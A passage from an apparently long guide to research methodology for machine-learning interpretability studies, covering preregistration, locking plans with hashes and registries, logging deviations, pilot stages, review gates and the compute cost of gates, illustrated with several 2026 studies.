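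The range shows that all of these conclusions were possible, but not how often each one came up. Some of the variation may also be real, since a different question or a larger anchor changes the experiment itself, and anchoring may well be stronger in some cases than in others. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

### A preregistered study of sign errors

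In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) preregistered separate plans for five models. Language models doing mathematics sometimes write a single wrong plus or minus sign and then carry out every later step correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues asked where in the network the wrong sign arises and whether intervening there would change it.

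The researchers used two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. Integration by parts is a calculus method whose formula adds a new minus sign each time the model applies it. They collected 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct. They used the first 1,000 as discovery data to choose the layers, the direction in activation space and the pass thresholds, and reserved the other 2,253 for the test.

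For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit. They estimated the lead at every layer and recorded the layer where it was largest. If that layer was in the last quarter of the network, they counted the decision as late. They then steered the model at two late layers. At the highest dose, they subtracted three times the activation's component along the direction that separates minus from plus. They counted an error as "flipped" if the other sign then had the higher logit.

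Before running the held-out test on a model, the researchers committed a plan with numerical thresholds for passing, the held-out data, and their choice of layers to git, which records successive versions of files. The table shows the held-out steering results for errors in which the model had written a minus. The first column covers both batches of data.

| Model | Determinant errors decided late | Determinant errors flipped | Integration errors flipped |
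|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

On integration by parts, between 70% and 100% of errors were late. So all five models settled the sign late, but the same edit flipped from 4% to 93% of errors. The 93% comes from only 14 cases and has a 95% interval of about 69% to 99%. An edit of the same size in a random direction flipped one of 923 errors across both batches, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the flips.

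The edit removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong, so it wasn't repairing mistakes as such. Agarwal and colleagues found this because they also ran the edit on correct answers. On determinants, it broke 131 of the 138 correct minus signs that Llama had written and none of its 72 correct plus signs.

### Which checks failed, and how demanding they were

Each model's plan contained six predictions. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one of Gemma's pass thresholds before taking any measurements. Of the 29 remaining checks, 23 passed and six did not.

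| Model | Prediction | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Errors arise late | At least 50% on each task | 42.9% and 39.7% |
| Gemma | Both chosen layers push towards the written sign | Above 0 | +0.913 and −0.353 |
| Gemma | One direction separates minus from plus | Minus cases lower | Reversed at two layers, correct at one |
| Gemma | Disabling the chosen layers together reduces the lead | Mean of −1.5 or lower, and 30% of cases beat random layers | −1.235 and 26.2% |
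| Mistral | Errors arise late | At least 60% on integration | 55.7% |
| Qwen | One direction separates minus from plus | Minus cases lower | Reversed at both layers |

Thirteen of the 29 bars were loosely worded, requiring only that a number be above or below zero, or that two numbers come in a certain order. These didn't inflate the total, since ten of the 13 passed, compared with 13 of the other 16. The loosely worded bars could fail, because the discovery data had come from different problems.

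Other thresholds were weak in ways that the total doesn't show. The plan for Qwen required at least 60% of errors to be late, and 90 of 147 (61%) were. With two fewer late errors, the check would have failed. The interval around the 61% runs from about 53% to 69%, so the true rate could be well below the threshold.

The steering thresholds also overlapped. To confirm the predictions, steering had to flip at least 5% of errors in Gemma, where it was expected to work, and no more than 10% in Phi, where it was expected not to. A result of 7% would have confirmed either prediction. The overlap didn't affect the outcome, because the actual rates under the registered counting rule were 27.3% for Gemma and 4.1% for Phi, but a single threshold for all five models would have been a better test.

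Agarwal and colleagues disclose two places where their scoring was lenient. They counted Llama's steering check as a pass although they had labelled it exploratory. Phi reached 92.2% for late errors on integration, below its 95% bar, but passed under a frozen rule that pooled the tasks. Leaving out the exploratory check and counting Phi's result as a failure gives a score of 21 of 28, nearly the same proportion as the original score.

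A larger concern is that the main text lists Gemma's frozen layers as 58 and 60, while the preregistration appendix lists 55 and 58. The appendix adds that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60, the layers that gave Gemma's strong steering results. If the appendix is right, the held-out data helped to choose those layers, so it can't independently test them. Readers can check both lists against the frozen files in the public repository.

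The main conclusion also depends on the definition of "localised". Agarwal and colleagues call Phi the best-localised model because its errors nearly always peak in the last quarter of the network. But they also found that about 15 of its 40 layers contribute to writing the sign, and that its lead was usually very large, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. An edit at two layers would probably do little there. So the study is good evidence that knowing roughly how deep in the network a decision occurs doesn't tell you whether a small edit will change it. It's weaker evidence about circuits that researchers have traced to a few specific components.

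Their explanation of why models differ is exploratory and doesn't fit all the data. They suggest that the edit works better on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already selected. But Llama, which they classify as the purest amplifier, had the highest flip rate.

### Strict numbers and easy tests

A threshold can look strict and still be impossible to fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer trained on bracket sequences. An explanation of the network had to match its behaviour, with an average divergence below 0.0001, and its weights, with an error below 0.001. It also had to predict the effects of two kinds of intervention with a correlation above 0.99.

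McCann's explanation cleared three of the four bars automatically. It was the trained network itself with its parts relabelled, so the weights matched exactly. To predict the effects of interventions, McCann first used attribution patching, a quick approximation, but its predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which in this setting equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, so a correlation of 0.9996 showed only that the code worked. Only the behavioural bar was a real test, and the result of 0.000174 missed it. McCann discloses all of this.

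The other bars became informative when McCann used the explanation of the first network to predict four others trained from different random seeds. The explanation met the bar for behaviour on three of the four networks. It missed the other three bars on all four, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69 where the plan required 0.99. Two of those three bars turned out to be the same measurement.

McCann also built a decoy by damaging the network's output weights. The decoy's behavioural divergence was 977 times that of the real network. Testing a decoy is a good way to check a pass threshold before registering it. When the claim is about a circuit, the researcher can run the planned analysis on discovery data with a circuit known to be wrong, and rewrite any test it passes.

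Zhu instead gave a confidence level for most predictions. Of the 14 predictions in the original study of merged models, seven held, four failed and three were split. Nine had both a numerical confidence and a clear outcome. Their average confidence was 59%, and five of the nine (56%) held. The sample is small, but Zhu seems to have been about as accurate as expected, and was clearly not registering only safe predictions. Four other predictions were labelled only "high" confidence, which readers can't score in this way.

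"Split" meant that the general claim held but the predicted range was wrong. For example, Zhu expected a certain share to fall between 4% and 8%, but it averaged 12.6%. Ten of the 14 predictions held if split results count as passes, but only seven did if they count as failures. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem when they called Gemma's reversed direction a near miss and Qwen's a miss, though both had come out in the wrong order at the main layers. It's simpler to register the general claim and the range as separate predictions, each of which can only pass or fail.

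### Readable neurons: 2% or 90%?

Two measurements of the same thing can differ widely if nobody has fixed the scoring rule. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. The blog thezvi quotes its main estimates, which come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative) have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that in Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 2% of neurons were judged readable.

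The two studies differed in almost every respect. The 2023 project used weaker tools to examine an older, smaller model, GPT-2 XL, and it counted whole neurons. In its test, one language model described each neuron, another used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and the neuron counted as readable only if the predictions were close enough. The new audit instead tests whether a neuron has one main job.

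Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer comparison. The 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points, so neither chance nor the choice of model can explain the gap. That leaves the tools and the scoring rule, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

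The rule for counting meanings affects the result. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings because he thinks the network treats them as similar. A stricter judge would count at least two meanings.

Cammarata argues that researchers have been too quick to call neurons mixed. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He says it detects V shapes, and points out that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Another neuron, in a language model, fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in them as well.

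Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does may still leave something out.

These positions are partly compatible, because a neuron can have one main job even if a description of that job fails to predict much of its activity. Knowing the main job may be enough for someone exploring a model, but ruling out dangerous behaviour also requires understanding the rest of the neuron's activity, and the 90% figure is little help with that. As thezvi points out, the figure also doesn't show that interpretability improved from 2% to 90%.

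Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and plans a technical companion paper. That paper could settle part of the dispute by fixing in advance the rule for deciding whether a neuron has "one main job". For instance, some judges could describe each neuron from half of its examples, and others could use the description to pick out the remaining examples from similar text. The study should apply the same rule to GPT-2 XL, with both old and new tools, and include decoys that mix examples from two unrelated neurons. If judges often find "one main job" in the decoys too, the 90% figure partly measures how good people and language models are at finding a common theme.

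### Locking the plan

The researcher needs evidence that the finished plan hasn't changed and that it existed before the results. A hash provides evidence only that the plan hasn't changed. It contains no date, so a researcher could write the plan after seeing the results and hash it then.

Git also records the order in which versions were saved. Each saved version, or commit, includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old version without changing the hashes of all the later ones. However, the dates come from the researcher's computer, and users can set them to anything. While the repository is private, a researcher can also rebuild the whole history without leaving any trace that outsiders could see.

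Agarwal and colleagues list the date and identifier of every freeze commit and report that they uploaded each one before the held-out run. If the repository was public at the time, the hosting service's records or another person's copy could confirm this, but the commit dates alone can't.

A public registry solves the problem by supplying a date from its own clock and keeping a copy that the researcher can't edit. Vaccaro recommends the registry of the Open Science Framework (OSF), where researchers have posted more than 100,000 studies. Xu and Chen registered the last of their four studies there. The steps are short:

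1. Put the plan, the prompts, the circuit file and the analysis script in one folder, and list the hash of each file.
2. Commit the folder to git and register the plan and the list of hashes. Files that must stay secret can stay out of the registry.
3. Download the registered copy and check its hash.
4. Run the test, and save the raw outputs with the time of each run.

Even a third-party timestamp on the plan doesn't prove that nobody had already run the test on a public model, so it is better, where possible, to register the plan for a model that hasn't been released yet.

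### Recording deviations

Researchers often run into problems they didn't foresee when they wrote the plan, and following a broken plan to the letter doesn't help. Vaccaro accepts deviations if researchers disclose and justify them. A useful log entry gives the date, the change, the reason, and which results anyone on the team had seen by then. How much the change weakens the claim usually depends on those results.

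| Deviation or revision | What the researchers had seen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one of Gemma's pass bars on the day of the freeze | No held-out measurements | That prediction received no verdict |
| Zhu added predictions for the next experiments | The results of the first experiment | The first verdict stood, and the new predictions applied only to later data |
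| Xu and Chen had not committed a set of hashes on time | The results, by the time they recorded the deviation | They reported the whole study as descriptive |

If nobody has seen relevant results, the researcher can amend the plan and lock the new version. Once someone has seen them, the paper should still report the registered analysis, with the revised one beside it and labelled exploratory. For example, Zhu's third prediction was about a difference between two prompt formats, and the data showed the reverse. Zhu recorded a failure, then froze new predictions to test the reversed pattern.

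Some changes affect the object of study rather than the analysis. McCann had planned to train the network with a penalty on its weights, but switched to a different penalty after finding that the original would prevent the network from reaching the behavioural bar. McCann disclosed the change, and the network still missed the bar. If it had passed, the result would have applied only to networks trained in the new way, and readers would have needed to know that McCann had changed the training so that the network could reach the bar.

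Xu and Chen's deviation, D001, was more procedural. Their fourth study tested whether an automatic search for prompts does worse on rare answers if the examples it learns from are unbalanced. They should have committed hashes of the model's inputs before the first call in the replication stage, but didn't. Nothing suggests that the inputs changed, but readers can't verify that they didn't. Xu and Chen therefore reported all the planned intervals as descriptive.

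This may seem harsh for a missing file, but they lost little by it because most of the intervals included zero anyway. The decision would have been much harder after a striking positive result. Researchers can make it easier by adding a downgrade rule to the schema. For example, the rule could make a verdict exploratory if the prompts, threshold or exclusions change after anyone has seen held-out scores.

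## Running pilots and review gates before the full experiment

A locked plan doesn't guarantee a usable result. The code may crash, the model may fail the task, or the metric may be unable to detect a real effect. Researchers who discover this during the full run have already used the computing time and may have exposed the held-out prompts. A pilot can find such faults on discovery data, where mistakes do little harm, and a review gate delays the full run until the researchers have fixed them.

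### Seven stages

This is one workable order for a circuit study. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | Question | Typical pass condition | Flaw it catches | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every code path, on about five prompts | Does all the code run? | No errors, and a rerun gives the same numbers | Broken options, missing files | An automatic check |
| 2. Task check | Can the model do the task? | At least 90% accuracy | No behaviour to explain | The written rule |
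| 3. Controls | Can the measurement tell a real effect from none? | It finds a planted circuit and rejects random ones | A blind or biased metric | A colleague who didn't write the code |
| 4. Variance estimate | How many templates does the test need? | The budget covers that number | A study too small to settle anything | The researcher and someone who knows statistics |
| 5. One full cell | Does one combination of settings work at full size? | It finishes within budget, with no missing outputs | Time, memory and length limits | Whoever pays for the computing |
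| 6. Review and freeze | Is the plan clear and worth running? | A reviewer signs it and the hashes match | Vague rules, late changes | Someone outside the team |
| 7. Full run | Does the claim hold? | The registered verdict rule | A false claim | The frozen script |

Everything before the full run uses only discovery prompts. If a stage fails, the researchers can repair the design and try again, as long as they log the attempt for the registration's pilot history.

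### Checking the code and the task

The first run should be tiny but cover every setting in the plan, because one broken option can remove a whole slice of the study. This happened in Mahale's grid, where the discovery objective never ran. The first run should also check that the analysis code can output every possible verdict. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), which compared how steering affects models in chat and in agents that use tools, checked 299 registered decision rules against the analysis code. For two of the rules, which belonged to a finished study, the code could not output any of the registered outcomes. Running the script on one set of invented results per verdict would reveal such gaps in minutes.

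A run can also succeed only on the researcher's own computer. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced an earlier study on rented machines, with a budget of four training runs. A run counted against the budget only after it passed a set of automatic checks, which could catch code that works locally because it imports a file missing from the repository.

The task check then shows whether the model has a behaviour to study. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, advises cancelling an expensive run if the base model already scores near 0% or 100%. A circuit study can usually go ahead with a score near 100%, because the logit difference still varies, but not with a score near 0%, because there is no behaviour to explain.

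A single hypothesis can fail this check while the rest of the study goes ahead. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of AI agents playing games, included a hypothesis about replaying the reasoning a model had written when it saw a clue. The researchers required such reasoning in at least 10 of 20 calls. They found it in none, then in 6 of 20 on a harder variant, so they dropped the hypothesis.

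Dropping a hypothesis also leaves fewer tests to correct for, which makes the remaining ones easier to pass. These researchers corrected only for the hypotheses they still planned to test, but checked that the results would also have survived the original correction. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* is stricter and keeps failed candidates in the correction with a p-value of 1. In its later causal stage, this applied to 30 of the 36 registered candidates, because only six passed the behavioural check on the confirmation data. One candidate passed on both sets of data, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. This approach is safer because removing weak candidates at a gate doesn't make the remaining tests easier to pass.

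### Positive and negative controls

A positive control contains a known effect, and a negative control contains none. Some controls for faithfulness take almost no work. The score must be 1 when the "circuit" is the whole model and 0 when it is empty, and any other result means the code is wrong. A harder positive control is a small network compiled from a known program, where the method should find the circuit that carries out the program.

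The blog post *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* recommends listing in the plan the controls that must fail, such as a random version of whatever the method is supposed to have learned. If one passes, the result is inconclusive, even if the main score is good. For every real intervention, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test* ran one control with the wrong operation, 32 in random directions of the same size, and four that should have changed nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself.

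Known-answer tests catch problems. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested its metric code on synthetic data before analyzing real data, and the code passed only four of six tests. One failure was tiny, with 99.78% of the variance explained where the test required 99.9%. In the other, an estimate was off by up to 0.057 when the tolerance was 0.02. An error that large is a good reason to replace the estimator, and it's much easier to choose a replacement fairly before anyone knows which estimator gives the better result.

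The baseline needs a positive control too. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes an experiment at Goodfire on splitting a network's weights into small pieces and grouping the pieces that work together. Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine, which compares the pieces' effects on the output, would beat coactivation, which groups pieces that matter on the same inputs.

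Under the plan, beating coactivation would count only if coactivation itself reached an AUC of at least 0.60. Here the AUC is the probability that the method rates two pieces of the same mechanism as more similar than two pieces of different mechanisms, so guessing gives 0.5.

On 27 decompositions with planted mechanisms, Fisher's groupings scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while coactivation's scored about 0. Mayner did not count this result because coactivation's AUC was only 0.47. On 20 published networks, where the AUC was above 0.99, coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher scored −0.01, which refuted the prediction.

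The gate prevented a misleading claim, but its threshold of 0.60 was low. Another method in the same experiment reached an AUC of 0.71 on the published networks and still grouped the pieces no better than chance, so it would have passed the gate as a working baseline. A better gate would test the baseline on the same score used in the final comparison. Mayner set the threshold before the run on published networks, but doesn't say whether that was also before the planted benchmark.

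Two other preconditions failed when Mayner moved to a language model with 67 million parameters. The plan required splitting the text by document, but the dataset didn't record which document each passage came from. Mayner reported no verdict on the original question and wrote a separate protocol for an amended one. One comparison for the amended question needed 256 matched pairs per cell, but the coactivation groups yielded none, so that comparison gave no result either. Inspecting the data format reveals missing document labels, so checks like that belong at the very start.

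### Sample size, one full cell and the freeze

A pilot can estimate how much scores vary between templates, which determines how many templates the test needs. If template averages have standard deviation σ and the researcher wants a 95% interval of plus or minus w, the number of templates is

k = (1.96σ / w)²

With σ = 0.15 and w = 0.05, this gives 5.88², or 35 templates. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of σ. If the 0.15 came from ten templates, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.27, and the number of templates needed between 17 and 116. A cautious researcher would plan for the upper part of that range. The 80% upper limit for σ, for instance, gives 58 templates.

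Pilots can also find the right range of settings. Pinto needed to know the steering strength at which a model's behaviour is halfway changed, which requires at least five strengths on both sides of that point, in chat and in the agent. Of 25 suitable sets of runs left from an earlier project, only one met this requirement. The earlier project had other aims, but this shows how easily a grid chosen without a pilot can miss the region of interest. Pinto then ran a small pilot in chat to find the region before running each full grid.

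The next step is to run one full cell, meaning one combination of settings at full size. This run shows the actual time and cost, and it reveals limits that five prompts won't reach. In *When the harness decides success*, three runs ended early because the model's reasoning used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for a summary. The full cell should therefore be the one most likely to fail, such as the one with the longest outputs. Results from a few cells can also inform predictions for the rest. Zhu ran two pilot cells, then froze numerical predictions before a sweep of 1,296.

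The reviewer then reads the plan and the pilot results, and should be free to reject the plan. Once the reviewer has signed, software can enforce the freeze. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts the experiment runs only if the plan exactly matches the committed version. One cell in that study kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would treat the cell as missing data if it failed again, and they did so when it failed.

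Similar software can protect the test data during the full run. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) studies language models that determine how many times to pass text through the same layers. Its program created a permanent marker file just before reading the sealed test set and would not run again once the file existed. An earlier gate in the same project had stopped two new methods because neither beat the best baseline by the required 0.02. The researchers explored the development data to find out why, then used what they learned to design a new preregistered study, which used the sealed test. Xu and Chen set a spending limit that paused their run at 700 yuan, or roughly $100.

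### When a gate saves compute

Suppose a share q of designs are flawed and a full run costs C. Without a gate, the lab pays C for every design and only 1 − q of them give a sound result. Each sound result therefore costs

C / (1 − q)

Now add a pilot that costs c, with a gate that stops a share s of flawed designs and a share f of sound ones. The lab pays c for every design, and pays C for the flawed and sound designs that get through:

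cost per sound result = [c + C(q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f))] / [(1 − q)(1 − f)]

The gate saves compute if this is less than C / (1 − q). Multiplying both sides by (1 − q)(1 − f) gives

c + C(q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)) < C(1 − f)

which simplifies to

c < qC(s − f)

So a gate is worth more when flaws are common, full runs are expensive and the pilot can distinguish flawed designs from sound ones. If s = f, the gate does no better than stopping designs at random, and it loses money even if it is very cheap.

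For example, if q = 0.4, C = 1,000 GPU-hours, c = 50, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, a lab with 100 designs would use the following amounts of compute.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots (GPU-hours) | 0 | 5,000 |
| Flawed designs run in full | 40 | 8 |
| Sound designs run in full | 60 | 57 |
| Full runs (GPU-hours) | 100,000 | 65,000 |
| Total (GPU-hours) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Cost per sound result | 1,667 | 1,228 |

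The gate breaks even when q = 50 / (1,000 × 0.75), or about 7%. A lab whose designs are nearly always sound would do better without it.

This calculation assumes that the lab can replace a stopped design at no cost. If each new design costs d, the condition becomes

c + fd < qC(s − f)

because the gate wastes a share f of the sound designs, so the lab needs more designs to get the same number of sound results. In the example, the gate still pays unless a new design costs more than the equivalent of 5,000 GPU-hours. The calculation also assumes that the lab notices when a full run was flawed. If it would publish the flawed result instead, the gate is worth more than the formula suggests.

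Additional gates save less compute than the first. After the first gate, only 8 of the 65 remaining designs are flawed, about 12%. A second pilot with the same compute requirements and accuracy would still save compute, since it now breaks even at 92 GPU-hours. But the remaining flaws are the ones the first pilot missed, and the second may miss most of them too. If it caught only 40%, it would have to use less than 43 GPU-hours to save compute, so a second pilot that took 50 would use more than it saved.

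### Gates in real studies

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, adopted gates after three failures. In their first attempt, they used measures too weak to detect the behaviour they were studying and signed the plan on the day they collected the data. In a later attempt, they ran six models instead of the planned two, without a signed plan, and ignored a check showing that the tasks were too easy or too hard. They also found that a proposed test of their pipeline produced fake data with the expected result built in, and the analysis would have treated that data as real.

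The final study tested whether giving a model a fictional identity changes the code it writes. It used 480 responses from two models and had five gates.

| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope | The models are exactly those in the locked list |
| 1. Signature | The plan is complete, its hashes match, and the lead researcher signed it at least 24 hours earlier |
| 2. Difficulty | The tasks are neither too easy nor too hard |
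| 3. Variance | The measured variation sets the number of runs per cell |
| 4. Run discipline | The settings stay fixed and nobody reads responses during collection |

According to the log, the agent running the study didn't call the models until the plan had an outside signature, and it stopped again when a setting didn't match the signed plan. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the signature from the public files.

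Several problems still got through. The prompt for one of the 12 tasks included notes that revealed what the hidden tests would check. Every identity received the same prompt, so this didn't favour any of them, but it did affect one robustness check, where a difference in output length narrowly passed the significance threshold only when the researchers included that task. No gate required anyone to read the final prompts, which would have taken a few minutes.

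Six responses also came back empty because the model had reached its token limit. All six came from one model on one task. They affected only three of the study's 96 cells, though in the worst cell four of the five responses were empty. Checking a single cell chosen at random would probably have missed the problem, and the ban on reading responses may have delayed its discovery. An automatic count of empty responses across the whole study would have exposed it without revealing the results for any identity.

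The difficulty gate showed that the tasks were too easy, since both models already passed more than 90% of the tests without a fictional identity. Making the tasks hard enough would have required artificial tricks, so Salomon and colleagues changed the study's aim instead, signing an amendment that made correctness a secondary outcome. They did this openly and before the main run, but the study could no longer show whether an identity improves the code.

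### Gates that redirect a study

A failed gate can also change the next stage instead of ending the project. In *Located But Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer trained to answer questions about cause and effect. In some scenarios, the model's activations contained the right causal information, but its answers followed a misleading correlation. Xun wanted to make the model use this information and preregistered three gates, all of which failed.

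| Question | Required | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the study measure the effect in enough scenarios? | 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 | The few measurable effects pointed to the tokens that describe the observations |
| Do the activations look similar for different kinds of evidence? | Similarity of 0.7 | 0.06 to 0.07 | One readout could not serve both kinds |
| Does a probe still work on unfamiliar scenarios? | AUC above a set floor | As low as 0.37 | Xun turned to changing the activations directly |

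The next stage succeeded, restoring 89% of the behaviour on average by replacing the activations at the observation tokens. But the replacements came from a corrected version of each scenario, which wouldn't be available in practice, so Xun built a detector to decide when to intervene.

The detector raised no false alarms in validation. In the final test, it fired on about 7% of ordinary outputs, above the 2% limit, and on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed the intervention. The validation set contained only eight scenarios, too few to check a 2% limit. Even with no false alarms in eight independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 31%. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 cases without a false alarm. A pilot's pass condition has to be one that its sample size can test.

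Xun then removed the detector and intervened every time. The error fell from 0.38 to 0.26, but the plan required 0.08, so Xun cancelled the follow-up experiment under one of the plan's rules. This probably saved little computing, since the final experiments took 4.22 GPU-hours in total. The rules were more useful for keeping the failures in the paper and stopping Xun from redefining success afterwards.

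### What gates have saved

Pinto describes one of the few cases with a reported cost. An experiment to test whether editing an agent's prompt format changes its response to steering would have cost about $205. A free check was run first to see whether the planned measurement could rank the edits. The check failed for all six combinations tested, so the planning software blocked the experiment.

In another of Pinto's experiments, two versions of an agent each produced 7,400 runs before reaching the gate, which required both to cover identical items. One had covered 199 items and the other 200, so the main questions went unanswered. If the mismatch was already in the input lists, comparing them beforehand would have caught it without running the agents. A gate that comes after most of the runs can still prevent a bad claim, but it can't save much compute.

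No published study appears to measure how much compute review gates save overall. Even Pinto's $205 is the price of an experiment that might have worked. A study would have to run some of the designs that the gates stopped to find out how many were flawed.

*ComputeWise* (2026) comes closer by measuring how AI research agents use GPUs. Over 148 runs on nine tasks, 52% of the GPU time went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%. A gate might reduce the unnecessary work but wouldn't fix poor scheduling. The tasks also weren't chosen to show how often agents waste compute in general. In all 13 runs of one data-filtering task, the agents followed written rules and trained no recipe that had failed a required check.

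### Ordering the checks and stopping early

Research can be modelled as a stochastic decision process, a series of steps with uncertain outcomes. Each step takes time and may show that the project can't succeed. The aim is to find any fatal problem as early as possible.

Suppose check A takes a hours and fails with probability p, while check B takes b hours and fails with probability r, independently of A. If we do A first, we need B only when A passes, so the expected time is a + (1 − p)b. The other order takes b + (1 − r)a. Doing A first is faster when

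p / a > r / b

The researcher should start with the check that has the highest chance of failure per hour. If running every code path takes one hour and fails 20% of the time, and a full cell takes ten hours and fails 30% of the time, running the code check first lowers the expected time from 10.7 hours to 9. The order also has to respect dependencies, since a circuit test makes no sense before the model has passed the task check. Before starting, the researcher should see whether they can answer the question with saved data. *What Broke & Why* reports 22 findings from two late research programmes, one of which reanalysed existing models for a small fraction of the cost of new experiments.

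Clinical trials use a related idea called futility stopping, in which a committee examines the data partway through and ends the trial if success has become too unlikely. For example, a trial might be designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect. If the two groups look the same at the halfway point, the chance of a significant result at the end is only about 21%, even if the true effect is as large as planned. Stopping for futility can miss real effects, but it doesn't increase the chance of a false positive. Stopping early for success does, unless the threshold for significance is stricter, because each look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive.

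A circuit study can use a simple version of this rule. If a claim must hold on at least 12 of 14 held-out templates, the researcher can stop after the third failure because the claim can no longer pass. The paper should still report that the claim failed and how many templates were tested.

Successive halving uses early stopping to choose among many options. A researcher might try 16 discovery methods for one GPU-hour each, keep the best eight for two hours each, then four for four hours and two for eight. Each round takes 16 GPU-hours, so the search uses 64, compared with 128 for giving every method eight hours. The search can discard a method that starts slowly but would have scored best. The winner's score is also too optimistic, because the researcher selected it for being high, so the claim still needs a test on fresh prompts. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early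 Training Telemetry* (2026), which forecasts from early signs whether a training run will fail, recommends letting a person decide whether to stop a run, because a wrong automatic decision could end a good one.

### How gates go wrong

Keeping pilot prompts out of the final test avoids a bias toward false positives. Researchers are often tempted to include them because the data have already been collected. Suppose the true effect is zero, and a study continues only if 20 pilot prompts show a positive effect. If the researcher then pools these with 80 new prompts, about 8% of the studies that continue will give a false positive on a one-sided test at the 5% level. The rate exceeds 5% because only pilots that showed a positive effect by chance pass the gate, and pooling carries that chance effect into the final test.

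Thresholds can also change. *From Plato to Aristotle* changed one pilot gate from a limit on time per run to a limit on throughput before anyone had evaluated it. Pinto could have gone ahead with a smaller version of the $205 experiment by counting only part of the failed free check, but refused because this would have meant choosing the part after seeing which one passed. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) fixed the criteria for success and for shelving each idea before collecting any pilot data, which reduced the temptation to adjust them after seeing the results.

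Small pilots can stop studies of real but weak effects. Suppose an effect is 0.3 standard deviations and a pilot tests for it on ten templates at the one-sided 5% level. The pilot will detect the effect only about 24% of the time, so f is 0.76. If the lab counts studies with no effect as flawed, s is 0.95. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the lab still uses about 1,486 GPU-hours per sound result, fewer than with no gate at all. The gate therefore looks worthwhile under the formula even though it rejects about three-quarters of the sound studies, because the formula leaves out the work of replacing them. If each new design takes even 35 GPU-hours, the gate no longer saves compute.

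The decision to go ahead after a pilot is better based on whether the design could detect an effect than on whether the pilot found one. To check this, the researcher can plant an effect of the smallest size worth finding and require the measurement to detect it at the planned sample size. This correctly allows a study to pass the gate even when the true effect is zero.

Gates can have bugs. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* found that more of the gate failures it investigated came from faults in the gate than from faults in the run. A faulty gate can also let through a study it should have stopped. One of Pinto's gates was supposed to require that steering have a large effect and beat random directions, but the code checked only the size of the effect. Applying the missing condition later would have removed one case. Researchers should test each gate on a run they have deliberately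 broken and on one they know is sound.

A review can cost more than the experiment. In the earlier example, the gate saves at most 300 GPU-hours per design, or $600 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Subtracting $100 for the pilot leaves $500, so if the review takes more than that in people's time, it would be cheaper to run everything. For an experiment like Xun's, which took a few GPU-hours, automatic checks and a short written plan are usually enough to avoid wasting compute. But held-out prompts can serve as a fresh test only once, so even a small run is worth reviewing carefully if it will use them up.

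## Releasing code and data that others can rerun

A study's conclusion is more convincing if independent researchers can rerun the study and reach the same conclusion. AI researchers now share code far more often than they did a decade ago, but a link to code doesn't guarantee that a rerun will work or give the same numbers.

### How common sharing is, and how much it helps

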